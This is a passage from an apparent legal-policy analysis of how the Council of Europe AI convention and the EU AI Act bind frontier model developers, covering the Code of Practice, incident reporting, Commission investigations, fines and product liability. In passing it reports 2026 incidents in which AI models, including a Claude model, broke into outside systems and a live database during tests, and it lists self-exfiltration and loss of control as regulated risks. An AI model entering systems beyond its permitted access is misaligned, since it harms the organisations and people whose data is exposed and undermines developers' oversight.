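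Research on systems that are not yet available for use is also exempt, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The summer's break-ins would probably not have been exempt, because one Claude model reached a live database during a test, and such intrusions can expose personal information. A party to the convention would then have had to show that it had measures in place to deal with the risk, but the treaty would have placed no obligations on Anthropic itself.

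#### Supervision without a court

Each party must set up or designate an independent national body with the powers and resources to oversee compliance. A Conference of the Parties, made up of the parties' own representatives, handles international supervision. Each party must report to the conference within two years of joining and periodically after that. The conference can discuss problems and make recommendations.

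The Council of Europe's AI convention gives no international body the power to fine a state or a company. If two parties disagree about what the convention means, they must settle the dispute through negotiation or other peaceful means. The convention gives no role to the European Court of Human Rights, which enforces a different treaty. A party can leave the convention on roughly three months' notice.

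### How a state's duty reaches a company

If the convention were in force, the United States had ratified it, and OpenAI ignored a risk that the convention covers, the United States might be in breach for lacking adequate measures. Another party could raise the matter with the US government, but it could not bring a claim against OpenAI under the convention. To act against the company, an authority would need a domestic law that created a duty and gave it the power to enforce that duty.

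In the EU, much of that law already exists. Treaties that the Union concludes bind its institutions and member states and form part of EU law, but a court will apply a treaty provision directly only if it is clear, precise and unconditional. An instruction to "adopt or maintain measures" meets none of these conditions, so any fine has to rest on a statute. The draft Council decision on ratification reproduced by EU Monitor provides for the convention to take effect "exclusively" through the AI Act and other relevant EU law.

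Ratification has therefore added no separate duty for a developer selling in Europe. It may still have some effect in court, because EU judges try to read legislation consistently with the Union's treaties. It would also matter if the EU repealed the AI Act, since the Union would then need another way to meet its obligations, though the replacement could be much weaker.

The process is longer in the United States, where the president can sign a treaty but the Constitution requires the consent of two-thirds of the Senate to ratify it. Even a ratified treaty may not be enforceable in court unless Congress has passed a statute to implement it. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court accepted that the United States had a duty under international law to comply with a judgment of the International Court of Justice about Mexican prisoners, but held that Texas courts did not have to follow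 the judgment because no federal law had made it binding in domestic courts.

Congress has sometimes passed laws to carry out international commitments. After the United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention, a 1998 statute let the government require chemical companies to report on their activities and admit international inspectors. No comparable federal statute exists for frontier AI.

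The AI convention also has a federal clause, under which a federal state may reserve the right to accept obligations in line with its division of powers, as long as the convention binds its central government. On matters that belong to the constituent states, the central government need only inform them of the provisions, give a favourable opinion, and encourage them to act. The United States could use this clause to avoid making commitments on behalf of California, one of the few US states with a frontier AI law.

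### The case for and against soft instruments

A frontier model can become ordinary in less time than most treaties take to negotiate. Soft instruments, which have no legal force, are much faster than treaties. The Council of Europe began work on its convention in 2019 and had one ratification seven years later. The Dumfries House Principles, ten principles for developing AI responsibly, took about two months from a meeting with King Charles III in Scotland to publication. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI signed them, as LaCasse reported in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* on 4 December 2026.

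Pledges also reach more of the relevant parties, because companies can sign them but cannot join treaties. The Seoul signatories include Chinese and Emirati developers as well as American ones. Participation in the convention was narrower. No African state took part in negotiating it, and Cameroon and Ghana joined the drafting committee as observers only in 2025, after the text was finished.

The best argument for non-binding instruments is that legislators later borrow from them. The convention's definition of an AI system comes from a non-binding OECD recommendation, and the AI Act's definition is very similar. Safety frameworks began as voluntary company documents, became an international promise in Seoul, and are now a legal duty in California. Schwab and colleagues cite a practitioner who expects more "convergence through practice", in which voluntary commitments gradually become common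 assessments, standards and market expectations.

Their own data give that view limited support. Only 22% of the provisions they mapped across twenty jurisdictions are in binding law. Definitions of general-purpose AI appear mostly in guidance and strategy documents, and three-quarters of the binding instruments do not define it. The vocabulary has therefore spread mainly to documents that no court will have to apply. Most of these instruments are only a few years old, so it is early to judge.

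Critics add that a pledge can give a false impression of control and relieve the pressure for legislation. The effect on legislation is difficult to test, because nobody knows what governments would have done without the pledges. There is better evidence for the false impression of control, since eight of the twenty Seoul signatories were missing from METR's count ten months after the deadline, and Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without the promised documentation. Qiao and colleagues want countries to coordinate verification so that outsiders can check safety commitments, compare them and track them over time. Calls for a new international oversight body go further.

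The policy writer Anton Leicht doubts that middle powers should pursue binding international rules. As Schwab and colleagues describe his view, international instruments cannot bind a US government that treats control over domestic AI development as a strategic imperative, so other countries should concentrate on how people deploy AI. He is probably right about the US for now, since it is absent from the Paris Call and has signed but not ratified the convention. But countries can regulate the models sold in their own markets without US agreement, and Schwab and colleagues argue that they can close many of the gaps in their domestic law first. Of the twenty jurisdictions in the study, only the EU has so far legally required developers to evaluate their models.

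## What EU law requires of frontier model developers

The EU's evaluation duty is in Chapter V of the AI Act, which covers general-purpose models. Any company that offers such a model in the EU has to document it. If the model is in the Act's top category, "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", the company must also test it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. These duties fall on the "provider", meaning whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. According to the European Commission, selling access to a model over the internet and offering it as a download both count as placing it on the market, wherever the company is based.

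The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, although the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Developers of models already on the market by 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The amendments of July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems. However, Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the old and new texts, shows no change to the systemic-risk threshold or the four duties that come with it.

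The 2027 deadline can also apply to versions released after August 2025. Developers build many products from a single pre-training run, the long and expensive first stage of training, and the European Commission treats every version that the same developer derives from one run as the same model. A version released in late 2026 could therefore have until August 2027 if an earlier version was on sale before August 2025. The Commission concedes that working out which deadline applies may require unpublished technical details. Readers cannot tell from the name "GPT-5.6 Sol", for instance, which deadline OpenAI has for that model.

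### Which models pose systemic risk

Article 51 places a model in the systemic-risk category if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. The total includes compute used to generate synthetic training data, unless the data are public, but excludes compute used to train the model that generated the data.

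The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. It lists the results of capability tests, the number of users and the model's access to tools among the criteria. The developer of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

Article 52 gives a developer two weeks to notify the Commission after its model crosses the threshold, or after the developer learns that it will. Before a large training run begins, the Commission expects developers to estimate whether the model will cross the threshold.

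A developer can contest the classification in the same notification. It has to show that its model, exceptionally, does not present systemic risks, for example because its capabilities fall short of the leading models'. Good safeguards generally do not support this claim, because in the Commission's view they reduce a model's risks without changing its category. The developer must meet the systemic-risk duties while the Commission considers the case. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when it informs the developer. If it rejects them, the duties apply from the day the model met the threshold, so contesting the classification does not delay them.

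The threshold of 10^25 operations may now be too low. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter wrote it for about 5 to 15 companies. In a statement that opens *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the text from the non-profit Future of Life Institute, they warned that hundreds of models could exceed the threshold within a few years. Article 51 requires the Commission to adjust the figure when necessary, but the official text of 27 July 2026 still has the original figure. Companies well behind the frontier can contest their classification, but each case takes up AI Office staff time that could go to examining the leading models.

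### Documents and a representative in the EU

Article 53 applies to all general-purpose models, with or without systemic risk. The developer must:

- keep technical documentation on how it trained, tested and evaluated the model, and give it to the AI Office on request;
- give companies that build products on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
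- publish a summary of the content it used for training.

Developers of open-source models are exempt from the first two requirements, unless the model poses systemic risk. The public sees only the training summary. A company that builds on a model and does not receive the information it needs can complain to the European Commission, which described the procedure in *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026).

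A developer based outside the EU must also appoint an EU representative before the model goes on the market. Under Article 54, the representative checks that the documentation exists and that the developer has met its obligations, keeps a copy of the documentation for ten years, and answers the AI Office's requests. If it has reason to think the developer is breaking the Act, it must end the arrangement and immediately tell the AI Office why. The representative cannot make the developer change a model, but its resignation would alert the AI Office to a problem the developer might otherwise not disclose.

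### The four duties for models with systemic risk

Article 55 adds four duties:

1. **Evaluation.** The developer must test the model with state-of-the-art methods and document the results. The tests must include adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour.
2. **Risk assessment and mitigation.** The developer must assess and reduce systemic risks from the model's development, sale or use.
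3. **Incident reporting.** The developer must keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", along with possible remedies.
4. **Cybersecurity.** The developer must adequately protect the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on.

These duties are binding but vague. A company and a regulator could disagree about what counts as "adequate" protection or "undue" delay. The Code of Practice supplies most of the missing detail.

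### The Safety and Security chapter of the Code

Independent experts appointed by the Commission wrote the Code over nine months, with comments from developers, civil society and other specialists. The Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright correspond to Article 53, and its Safety and Security chapter corresponds to Article 55. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the Safety and Security chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models.

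A signatory must first write a safety framework. In it, the company must divide each systemic risk into tiers, explain which tiers it considers acceptable and describe the safeguards it would need at each tier. It must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached, and name who in the company is responsible for managing the risks. The company must adopt the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model, and at least two weeks before release.

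During development, the signatory runs lighter tests at points chosen in advance, such as after a certain amount of training. Before release, it must carry out a full risk assessment that covers four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; offensive hacking; and harmful manipulation of people. Testers must try as hard to bring out a dangerous capability as a realistic attacker would. If the signatory finds a risk unacceptable under its own criteria, it must add safeguards and assess the model again.

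The signatory reports all this to the AI Office in a Model Report when it releases the model, and updates the report at least every six months for its most capable models. It must normally also have independent outside evaluators test the model. It can skip this if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if the signatory searched early and found no qualified evaluators. The second exception is reasonable while few qualified evaluators exist, but the AI Office will have to check how hard the signatory looked.

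Like the Seoul commitments, the Code lets each company set its own limit on risk. But under the Code, a signatory must justify its limit to an authority that can investigate the company and fine it if the result falls short of Article 55's requirements.

### Reporting serious incidents

For Article 55, the Commission counts an incident as serious if the model directly or indirectly causes death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Commission also counts serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model, such as the theft of its parameters or a model copying itself out of the developer's systems.

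Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) summarises the Code's timetable. The first report is due within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity:

| Incident | First report due |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

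The signatory then sends updates every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The Commission has published a form for these reports, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models*.

Whether the break-ins of summer 2026 meet this definition is debatable. The Commission's explanation mentions "cyberattacks" in a sentence about breaches related to the model or its infrastructure, so the term might cover only attacks on the developer. An intrusion that exposed personal data could instead qualify as a breach of fundamental-rights law, with a 15-day deadline. The answer also depends on how far the Act covers a model that has not reached the market. Even if the deadlines apply, they run from the day the signatory learns that its model was involved, so the week OpenAI reportedly took to discover the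 Hugging Face breach would not count against it. A signatory that detects incidents slowly might still violate its duty to keep track of them.

### The dispute over optional risks

The list of risks that developers must consider caused a dispute before the Code was finished. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) moved risks to fundamental rights and democracy onto a list that developers could choose whether to consider, though it described its changes mainly as streamlining and clarification.

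Seven of the European Parliament's negotiators on the AI Act objected in a letter to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge of technology. Carme Artigas, who had negotiated for the member states under Spain's presidency, also signed it. They argued that the Act's definition of systemic risk expressly includes harm to fundamental rights and to society as a whole, and that a code could not narrow what legislators had agreed. In their view, the drafters had confused the test for classifying a model with the scope of the risk assessment. A model's capabilities help determine whether the Act classifies it as a systemic-risk model, but once it does, the developer has to assess every kind of systemic risk the model poses.

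The definition can also be used to argue the opposite, because it requires a systemic risk to be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. If a much weaker model would discriminate against job applicants just as badly, the discrimination is arguably not specific to those capabilities, and other EU laws deal with it.

The final Code is a compromise. Signatories must consider whether their models pose systemic risks to fundamental rights or society, and must deal with any they identify, but only the four risks listed above are compulsory in every case. The negotiators were right that the Act does not make risks to rights optional. Their suggestion that a developer must treat all such risks as systemic is less convincing, because it would make the Act's words about high-impact capabilities nearly redundant. A court could still decide that the Act requires more than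 the Code does.

### What signing the Code does in law

Developers that sign the code of practice have the same statutory duties as other developers, but signing gives them a recognised way to show that they comply. Articles 53 and 55 allow developers to rely on a code of practice until a harmonised standard is available, and the European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that this code is adequate. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission promises signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty.

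Following the Code gives a company weaker assurance than the presumption of conformity that comes with a harmonised standard. According to the Code's statement of objectives, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, following it is not "conclusive evidence of compliance". A company could therefore keep every commitment in the Code and still breach the Act.

Breaking a commitment in the Code is not an offence in itself. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes in *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI* that the Code creates no legally binding obligations and does not extend existing ones. If a signatory released a model without the promised outside evaluation, the Commission could not fine it for that alone. It would have to establish a breach of Article 55, although the missing evaluation would be good evidence. During the first year, which ended on 2 August 2026, the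 AI Office also treated signatories that had not yet implemented everything as acting in good faith.

A company that does not sign the Code must demonstrate "alternative adequate means" of compliance, which the Commission assesses. In its guidelines, the Commission suggests that such companies compare their own measures with those in the Code and explain any gaps. It also warns that they may receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about how they work.

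### Who signed and who refused

Kroet (2025) reported that 26 companies were among the first to sign the Code, including Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI. In September 2026 the Commission listed 21 full signatories, including those five as well as Anthropic, Mistral AI and Cohere. Google signed despite its publicly stated concern that the Act and the Code could slow AI development in Europe.

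Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Code's Safety and Security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright obligations. The company said it supported AI safety but that other parts of the Code would harm innovation and that the copyright provisions overreached.

Meta refused to sign any part of the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainties for developers and went far beyond the Act. The second complaint has some basis, since the Act does not set a five-day deadline or require a report every six months. But those details do not bind a company that has not signed, and refusing to sign leaves Meta less certain of what the Commission will accept. Of the four developers whose models broke into outside systems in 2026, only Meta has not signed. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba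 have not signed either.

### A worked example

Suppose a Canadian company plans a model with 500 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of training text. By the usual estimate, training will take:

6 × (5 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 6 × 10^25 operations

That is six times the EU threshold. If the run lasts 120 days at a steady pace, the model will cross the threshold after 20 days, but the company knows this as soon as it settles the plan on 4 January 2027. The company signs the Code and intends to sell access in the EU from 1 June.

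| Date | What the company must do | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| By 18 January 2027 | Notify the Commission, with any arguments against classification | Article 52 |
| By 15 February 2027, if it notified on 18 January | Adopt its safety framework | Code |
| Before 1 June 2027 | Appoint a representative in the EU | Article 54 |
| By 1 June 2027 | Have its documentation and copyright policy ready and publish the training summary | Article 53 |
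| By 1 June 2027 | Complete the full risk assessment and outside evaluation, and send the Model Report | Code, to show compliance with Article 55 |
| By 1 December 2027 | Update the Model Report, if the model is still among its most capable | Code |
| Until 1 June 2037 | Have its representative keep the technical documentation | Article 54 |

On 10 August 2027 the company learns that thieves have copied the model's parameters. Under the Code, its first report is due by 15 August.

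If the company had not signed, it would still have to notify the Commission, appoint a representative and prepare the documents. It would also have to evaluate the model, reduce its risks, secure it and report the theft without undue delay. It could propose its own methods and timetable, but would have to persuade the Commission that they were adequate. If it ignored the duties altogether, it would risk a fine whether or not it had signed.

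### Compensation under the Product Liability Directive

The AI Act gives people harmed by a model no right to compensation from its developer, but the EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) may. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and it applies to products placed on the market or put into service after that date. The 1985 directive it replaces still covers earlier products. Nannini and colleagues list the new directive among the laws that providers of AI agents must follow alongside the AI Act.

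The old directive left it unclear whether software was a product. The new one expressly covers software, including AI systems, whether customers install it or use it over the internet. It exempts free and open-source software unless someone supplies it in the course of a business. The manufacturer of a defective component can be liable as well as the manufacturer of the finished product, so if a defective AI model makes a medical app faulty, the model's developer could be liable too.

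Only natural persons can claim, although an insurer that has paid a victim may take over the claim, and a consumer organisation may sue on behalf of several victims where the law allows it. They can claim for:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm;
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used exclusively for professional purposes;
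- destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes.

Claimants must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Such proof would be hard to obtain for an AI model whose workings only the developer can examine, so a court can order the company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if it refuses. The court must also presume a defect if the product breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered. A breach of Article 55 might therefore help a claimant, but no court has yet decided whether such a broad duty counts as a product safety requirement.

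If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the Union. The directive defines "representative" broadly enough that it might include the one a developer appoints under the AI Act, which would make that role considerably riskier.

Even if the directive had already applied, it would not have helped Hugging Face or the three organisations whose systems Claude entered, because only natural persons can claim under it. It also would not have helped people whose personal information was in a database that a model only read, because the directive covers the loss or corruption of data but does not treat a breach of privacy, on its own, as damage. Those people would have to rely on data protection law, and the organisations on ordinary national rules about negligence or unlawful access.

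A directive does not by itself impose obligations on private companies, so a victim in a member state that has not yet implemented this one in national law cannot use it directly against an AI developer.

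## How the European Commission can investigate and punish a developer

Only the European Commission can enforce the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models, though people harmed by a defective model may be able to sue its developer. The Commission can demand documents, test the model, fine the developer and require the developer to withdraw the model. As of 6 December 2026, it had publicly used only its power to demand documents.

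### Models, systems and who supervises them

The AI Act distinguishes a model, such as Claude, from an AI system, the product people use. Under Article 88, the Commission has exclusive power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models and must assign that work to the AI Office. So a national authority cannot fine OpenAI for a fault in a GPT model, though it can ask the Commission to act if its own investigation requires it.

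National market surveillance authorities, which check products already on sale, supervise most AI systems. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, calls this arrangement a "hybrid enforcement model".

Regulation 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved part of this work to Brussels. Under the amended Article 75, the AI Office alone supervises AI systems whose developer, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying model. National authorities keep four kinds of system even then:

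- systems in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices;
- systems for running critical infrastructure, such as electricity supply;
- certain systems that police forces, border authorities and financial institutions provide;
- systems for use in the administration of justice.

The AI Office also supervises any system that forms part of a very large online platform or search engine under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online services. ChatGPT qualifies on both grounds, because OpenAI built the model and the Commission has designated ChatGPT a very large search engine (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

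If a start-up in Lyon builds a recruitment tool on Claude, French authorities supervise the tool and the Commission supervises Claude. If Anthropic sold the tool itself, the Commission's AI Office would supervise both, but French authorities would still supervise a French employer's use of the tool.

If an authority cannot finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the model, it can ask the AI Office for help. The AI Office then has 30 days to supply whatever information it considers relevant.

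### Who can prompt the Commission to act

The AI Office must consult the member states' AI Board before evaluating a model, but the Board cannot veto the evaluation. An Advisory Forum of companies, academics and civil society groups gives broader advice on how to apply the Act.

The Scientific Panel has more influence over individual cases. The Commission appointed its 60 independent experts on 1 June 2026, according to the Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). They serve renewable two-year terms and cannot work for an AI developer. The Commission lists the members' choice for chair as Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who co-wrote the study of 24 countries' readiness to govern advanced AI.

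Under Article 90, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk category. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the detailed rules. A majority of the panel's 60 members, at least 31, must support an alert. The AI Office then has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to decide whether to use its powers or close the matter.

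The panel can also ask the Commission to demand information from a developer on its behalf. Only a third of the members need to support such a request, but the AI Office can refuse it as unnecessary or disproportionate. Members may start work on an alert without being asked, although the rules provide pay only for tasks that the AI Office has requested. On 9 October 2026 the panel held a special meeting on incidents in which developers lost control of their models. The Commission's brief notice about the meeting does not mention an alert.

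A company that builds on a developer's model can complain to the Commission about that developer but must identify itself, according to the Commission. This requirement may deter a small company whose product depends on the model. People with a professional connection to a developer can report anonymously through a separate whistleblower tool.

Other victims, such as a company whose systems a model has entered, have no direct right under the Act to complain to the Commission about a model. The Future of Life Institute suggests they could use Article 85 instead, which lets anyone complain to a market surveillance authority about a suspected breach. The authority could then ask the Commission to act. The institute accepts that this reading is untested, since Article 85 may cover only the AI systems that the authority itself supervises.

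### Dialogue and requests for information

A case usually starts with talks, which the Act calls a "structured dialogue". The AI Office may hold them before it requests information, access to a model or corrective measures. It can ask about internal tests and safeguards, and the developer can offer changes. The Act does not require these talks, so a developer cannot delay a formal request by refusing to take part.

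If talks are not enough, the Commission can use Article 91 to request the documents the Act requires developers to keep, and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, what the developer must provide, the deadline, and the possible fines for false, incomplete or misleading answers. A lawyer may reply for the developer, but the developer remains responsible for the answer.

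The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their Article 55 duties. In October the Commission also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's break-ins. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) calls this the rules' first enforcement test.

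The safer reading is that developers had to answer the August requests, even though these were titled "Simple request for information". Under the Digital Omnibus's rules on AI systems, a company may ignore a "simple request", though any answer it gives must be correct and not misleading. The AI Office has to issue a formal decision to make an answer compulsory. Article 91 makes no such distinction for models. The developer "shall supply the information requested", and Article 101 lets the Commission fine a developer that does not.

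### Testing the model

Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate a model itself, either to check whether the developer is complying with the Act when the information it has gathered is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks at EU level. It can appoint outside experts, including members of the Scientific Panel, to do the testing.

The details of access are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July. The Commission must specify what access it wants and by when. This may include:

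- the model's source code and weights, which are the parameters it learned in training;
- the computers that host the model;
- the ability to inspect and change the state of the system while testers are using it;
- every level of access that the developer's own employees have.

The developer must not impose limits that would materially impede the evaluation. The Commission can also set a minimum speed and capacity for the connection, so that the developer cannot provide access that is too slow to use.

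The Commission can require the developer to switch off any logging of the testers' activity, as far as the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality require. Otherwise the developer could learn the test questions and train the model to pass them. But developers also use logs to detect intruders, so switching them off could make it easier to steal the weights while the testers are connected. Outside experts have to maintain proper security protocols, but for the most capable models, testing on the developer's own premises would be safer than letting testers take a copy of the weights.

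When choosing experts, the Commission must consider their ties to the developer and its competitors, including contracts from at least the previous 12 months. The developer can object that an expert is not independent or not qualified, but the Commission decides.

The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* (2026) reported in July that the AI Office and its outside evaluators had struggled to get access to some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos. At the time, the Commission could not fine a developer for refusing access, but it now can.

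### Ordering changes or withdrawal

Article 93 lets the Commission request three kinds of measure "where necessary and appropriate":

1. steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and the EU representative;
2. measures to reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at EU level;
3. restricting sales of the model, withdrawing it or recalling it.

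The Commission can fine a developer that does not comply with its requests. Article 94 gives developers the procedural rights in the EU's general market surveillance law. These include at least ten working days to comment before an authority takes a measure, unless the matter is urgent.

The first item on the list omits Article 55, which contains the four duties for models with systemic risk, including cybersecurity. Suppose the Commission learned from a developer's documents that its model weights were poorly protected. The Commission could fine the developer for breaching Article 55, but it could not use the first item to require better protection, and it could use the second only after evaluating the model. The third item does not require an evaluation, so in theory it would be easier for the Commission to demand that the developer withdraw the model than to demand that it protect the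 weights better.

The legislators may have meant the second item to cover Article 55. It fits a dangerous capability that testers can find in the model, but it fits poorly with an unreported incident or a careless security team, since evaluating the model is unlikely to reveal either. In practice, the threat of a fine may persuade the developer to fix the problem anyway.

A developer of a model with systemic risk can also offer commitments during a structured dialogue. The Commission can make them binding and close the case. If the developer breaks them, the Commission can reopen the case. However, Article 101 does not list a broken commitment among the grounds for a fine, so to impose one the Commission would have to argue that the commitment counted as a requested measure, or prove an underlying breach of the Act. For AI systems, by contrast, the Digital Omnibus expressly allows a fine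 for breaking a binding commitment.

Withdrawal is the most powerful measure against a company that sells access to a model over the internet, because it can cut off European customers at once. It is much less effective if the company has published the weights, since users keep the copies they have downloaded.

### Interim measures

The July regulation newly allows the Commission to order interim measures, including a ban on placing a model on the market, before it opens proceedings. The Commission may do this only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and it makes a prima facie finding of infringement, meaning that the evidence at first sight points to a breach.

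The Commission's authority to give itself this power is doubtful. Articles 88 to 94 and 101 of the Act do not mention interim measures. The Commission adopted the regulation under Article 92(6), which provides for detailed arrangements for evaluations, and Article 101(6), which provides for procedures and safeguards in cases that may lead to a fine. The regulation is an implementing act, which under the EU treaties can fill in the details of a statute but cannot add to it.

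The Commission's best precedent for ordering interim measures is *Camera Care* (1980), a competition case. The regulation then in force, like the AI Act, did not mention such measures, but the Court of Justice held that the Commission could order them because its power to end an infringement would otherwise be ineffective. The Commission could likewise argue that its power to withdraw a model under Article 93 includes the power to ban it temporarily.

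A developer could reply that legislators have since expressly granted the power to order interim measures in the 2003 regulation on competition cases and in the DSA, but not in the AI Act. The DSA also requires interim measures to have a fixed duration, whereas the July regulation sets no time limit.

The Commission has a reasonable case for a temporary ban on sales, particularly if it also requests the ban under Article 93. Its case for ordering a developer to stop an internal test would be much weaker, because Article 93 does not clearly provide for such an order. A developer that ignored an interim order could also argue that it had committed no separate offence, since Article 101 allows fines for ignoring measures "under Article 93" and does not mention interim measures. No court has ruled on these questions.

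### Preliminary findings and the developer's reply

The Commission opens formal proceedings when it is considering a fine. It can use its investigative powers before then, so a developer may already have answered several requests and given testers access to its model when proceedings begin. If the Commission finds no grounds for a fine, it must issue a decision closing the proceedings. It can reopen them if, for instance, it relied on misleading information or the model's risks have changed significantly.

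Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The reply can be up to 50 pages long, with at most 4,700 characters per page, not counting annexes containing evidence. The developer can ask for more time if it gives good reasons before the deadline.

Three weeks is a short time to dispute how a frontier model behaves, but the developer knows its own model and will usually have been dealing with the AI Office for months. A bigger problem may be that it cannot see the Commission's file until the preliminary findings arrive.

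The developer then receives the documents that the findings mention, with other companies' business secrets removed. Only named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally see the rest of the file in full, and they may not pass it on to the developer. The developer's engineers, who would be best able to spot a technical mistake, may therefore never see some of the evidence. The outside advisers have one week to ask for a version of a document that they can share with the developer. Neither the developer nor its advisers have a right to see the internal papers of the Commission, the AI Board or the Scientific Panel.

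### How large a fine can be

Article 101 allows the Commission to fine a developer that intentionally or negligently:

- breaches the relevant provisions of the Act;
- ignores a request for documents or information, or gives an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer;
- fails to take a measure requested under Article 93;
- refuses access to a model for an evaluation.

The Act does not define the "relevant provisions" in Article 101. The Future of Life Institute argues that they include procedural duties as well as the duties in Articles 53 and 55, so a developer could be fined for not notifying the Commission of a model above the compute threshold. This is the natural reading, because Article 101 does not limit the phrase to the main safety duties.

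The maximum fine is 3% of the developer's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. If T is annual turnover in euros:

maximum fine = the larger of 0.03 × T and 15,000,000

The two amounts are equal when T is €500 million. Below that level, the fixed amount applies and takes a larger share of a smaller company's income.

| Worldwide turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine | Maximum as share of turnover |
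|---|---|---|---|
| €100 million | €3 million | €15 million | 15% |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million | 3% |
| €2 billion | €60 million | €60 million | 3% |
| €40 billion | €1.2 billion | €1.2 billion | 3% |

These are upper limits. The Commission has to consider the nature, gravity and duration of the breach and keep the fine proportionate. It must also take account of any commitments the developer has made, including in the Code of Practice.

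When a developer belongs to a larger group, the maximum fine could be much higher if the whole group's turnover counts. Article 101 refers to the turnover of the "providers" and does not specify whether that includes the parent company's turnover. In competition and data protection cases, EU courts look at the whole economic group, but those laws use the word "undertaking", which has a settled meaning that includes the group. The Commission will probably argue for the same approach under Article 101.

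A 3% fine is large, but a developer might still risk it rather than delay an important model by several months while competitors released theirs. A fine is also hard to collect from a company with few assets in Europe. Withdrawal from the EU market would usually be a stronger threat.

### Time limits and court review

The Commission must impose a fine within five years of the conduct. If the conduct continues or recurs, the period starts when it stops. Each formal step in the investigation, even an invitation to a structured dialogue, restarts the five-year period, but the total cannot normally exceed ten years. For example, if a breach ended in March 2027, the Commission would have until March 2032. A request for information in March 2028 would extend that to March 2033, and further steps could extend it to March 2037 at the latest. Once a fine becomes final, the Commission has five years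 to enforce it, subject to similar extensions.

A developer can challenge a Commission decision in the EU's General Court within about two months, and can then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. The decision stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it, which the developer must request and show to be urgent. Suspension matters most to a company that the Commission has ordered to withdraw its model.

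The EU courts have "unlimited jurisdiction" over fines, so they can cancel, reduce or increase them. A developer that appeals a fine therefore takes a small risk of paying more. For other decisions, such as a demand for access or a withdrawal order, the courts decide only whether the decision was lawful. They can annul it but cannot replace it with their own. The limitation period stops running while a case is before the Court of Justice.

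### Weaker powers over models than over systems

The first paragraph of Article 101, which gives the Commission its power to punish developers, mentions only fines. The article later refers in passing to fixing the amount of a "fine or periodic penalty payment", the latter being a sum that a company owes for each day it fails to comply. The July regulation also sets time limits for periodic penalties.

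That is probably not enough, because the Court of Justice held in *Könecke* (1984) that even a non-criminal penalty needs a clear and unambiguous legal basis. The Digital Omnibus makes the gap more obvious by expressly granting daily penalties, along with other powers, over the AI systems that the AI Office supervises.

| Power | Over general-purpose models | Over AI systems under the AI Office |
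|---|---|---|
| Require information | Yes | Yes |
| Require access for testing | Yes | Yes |
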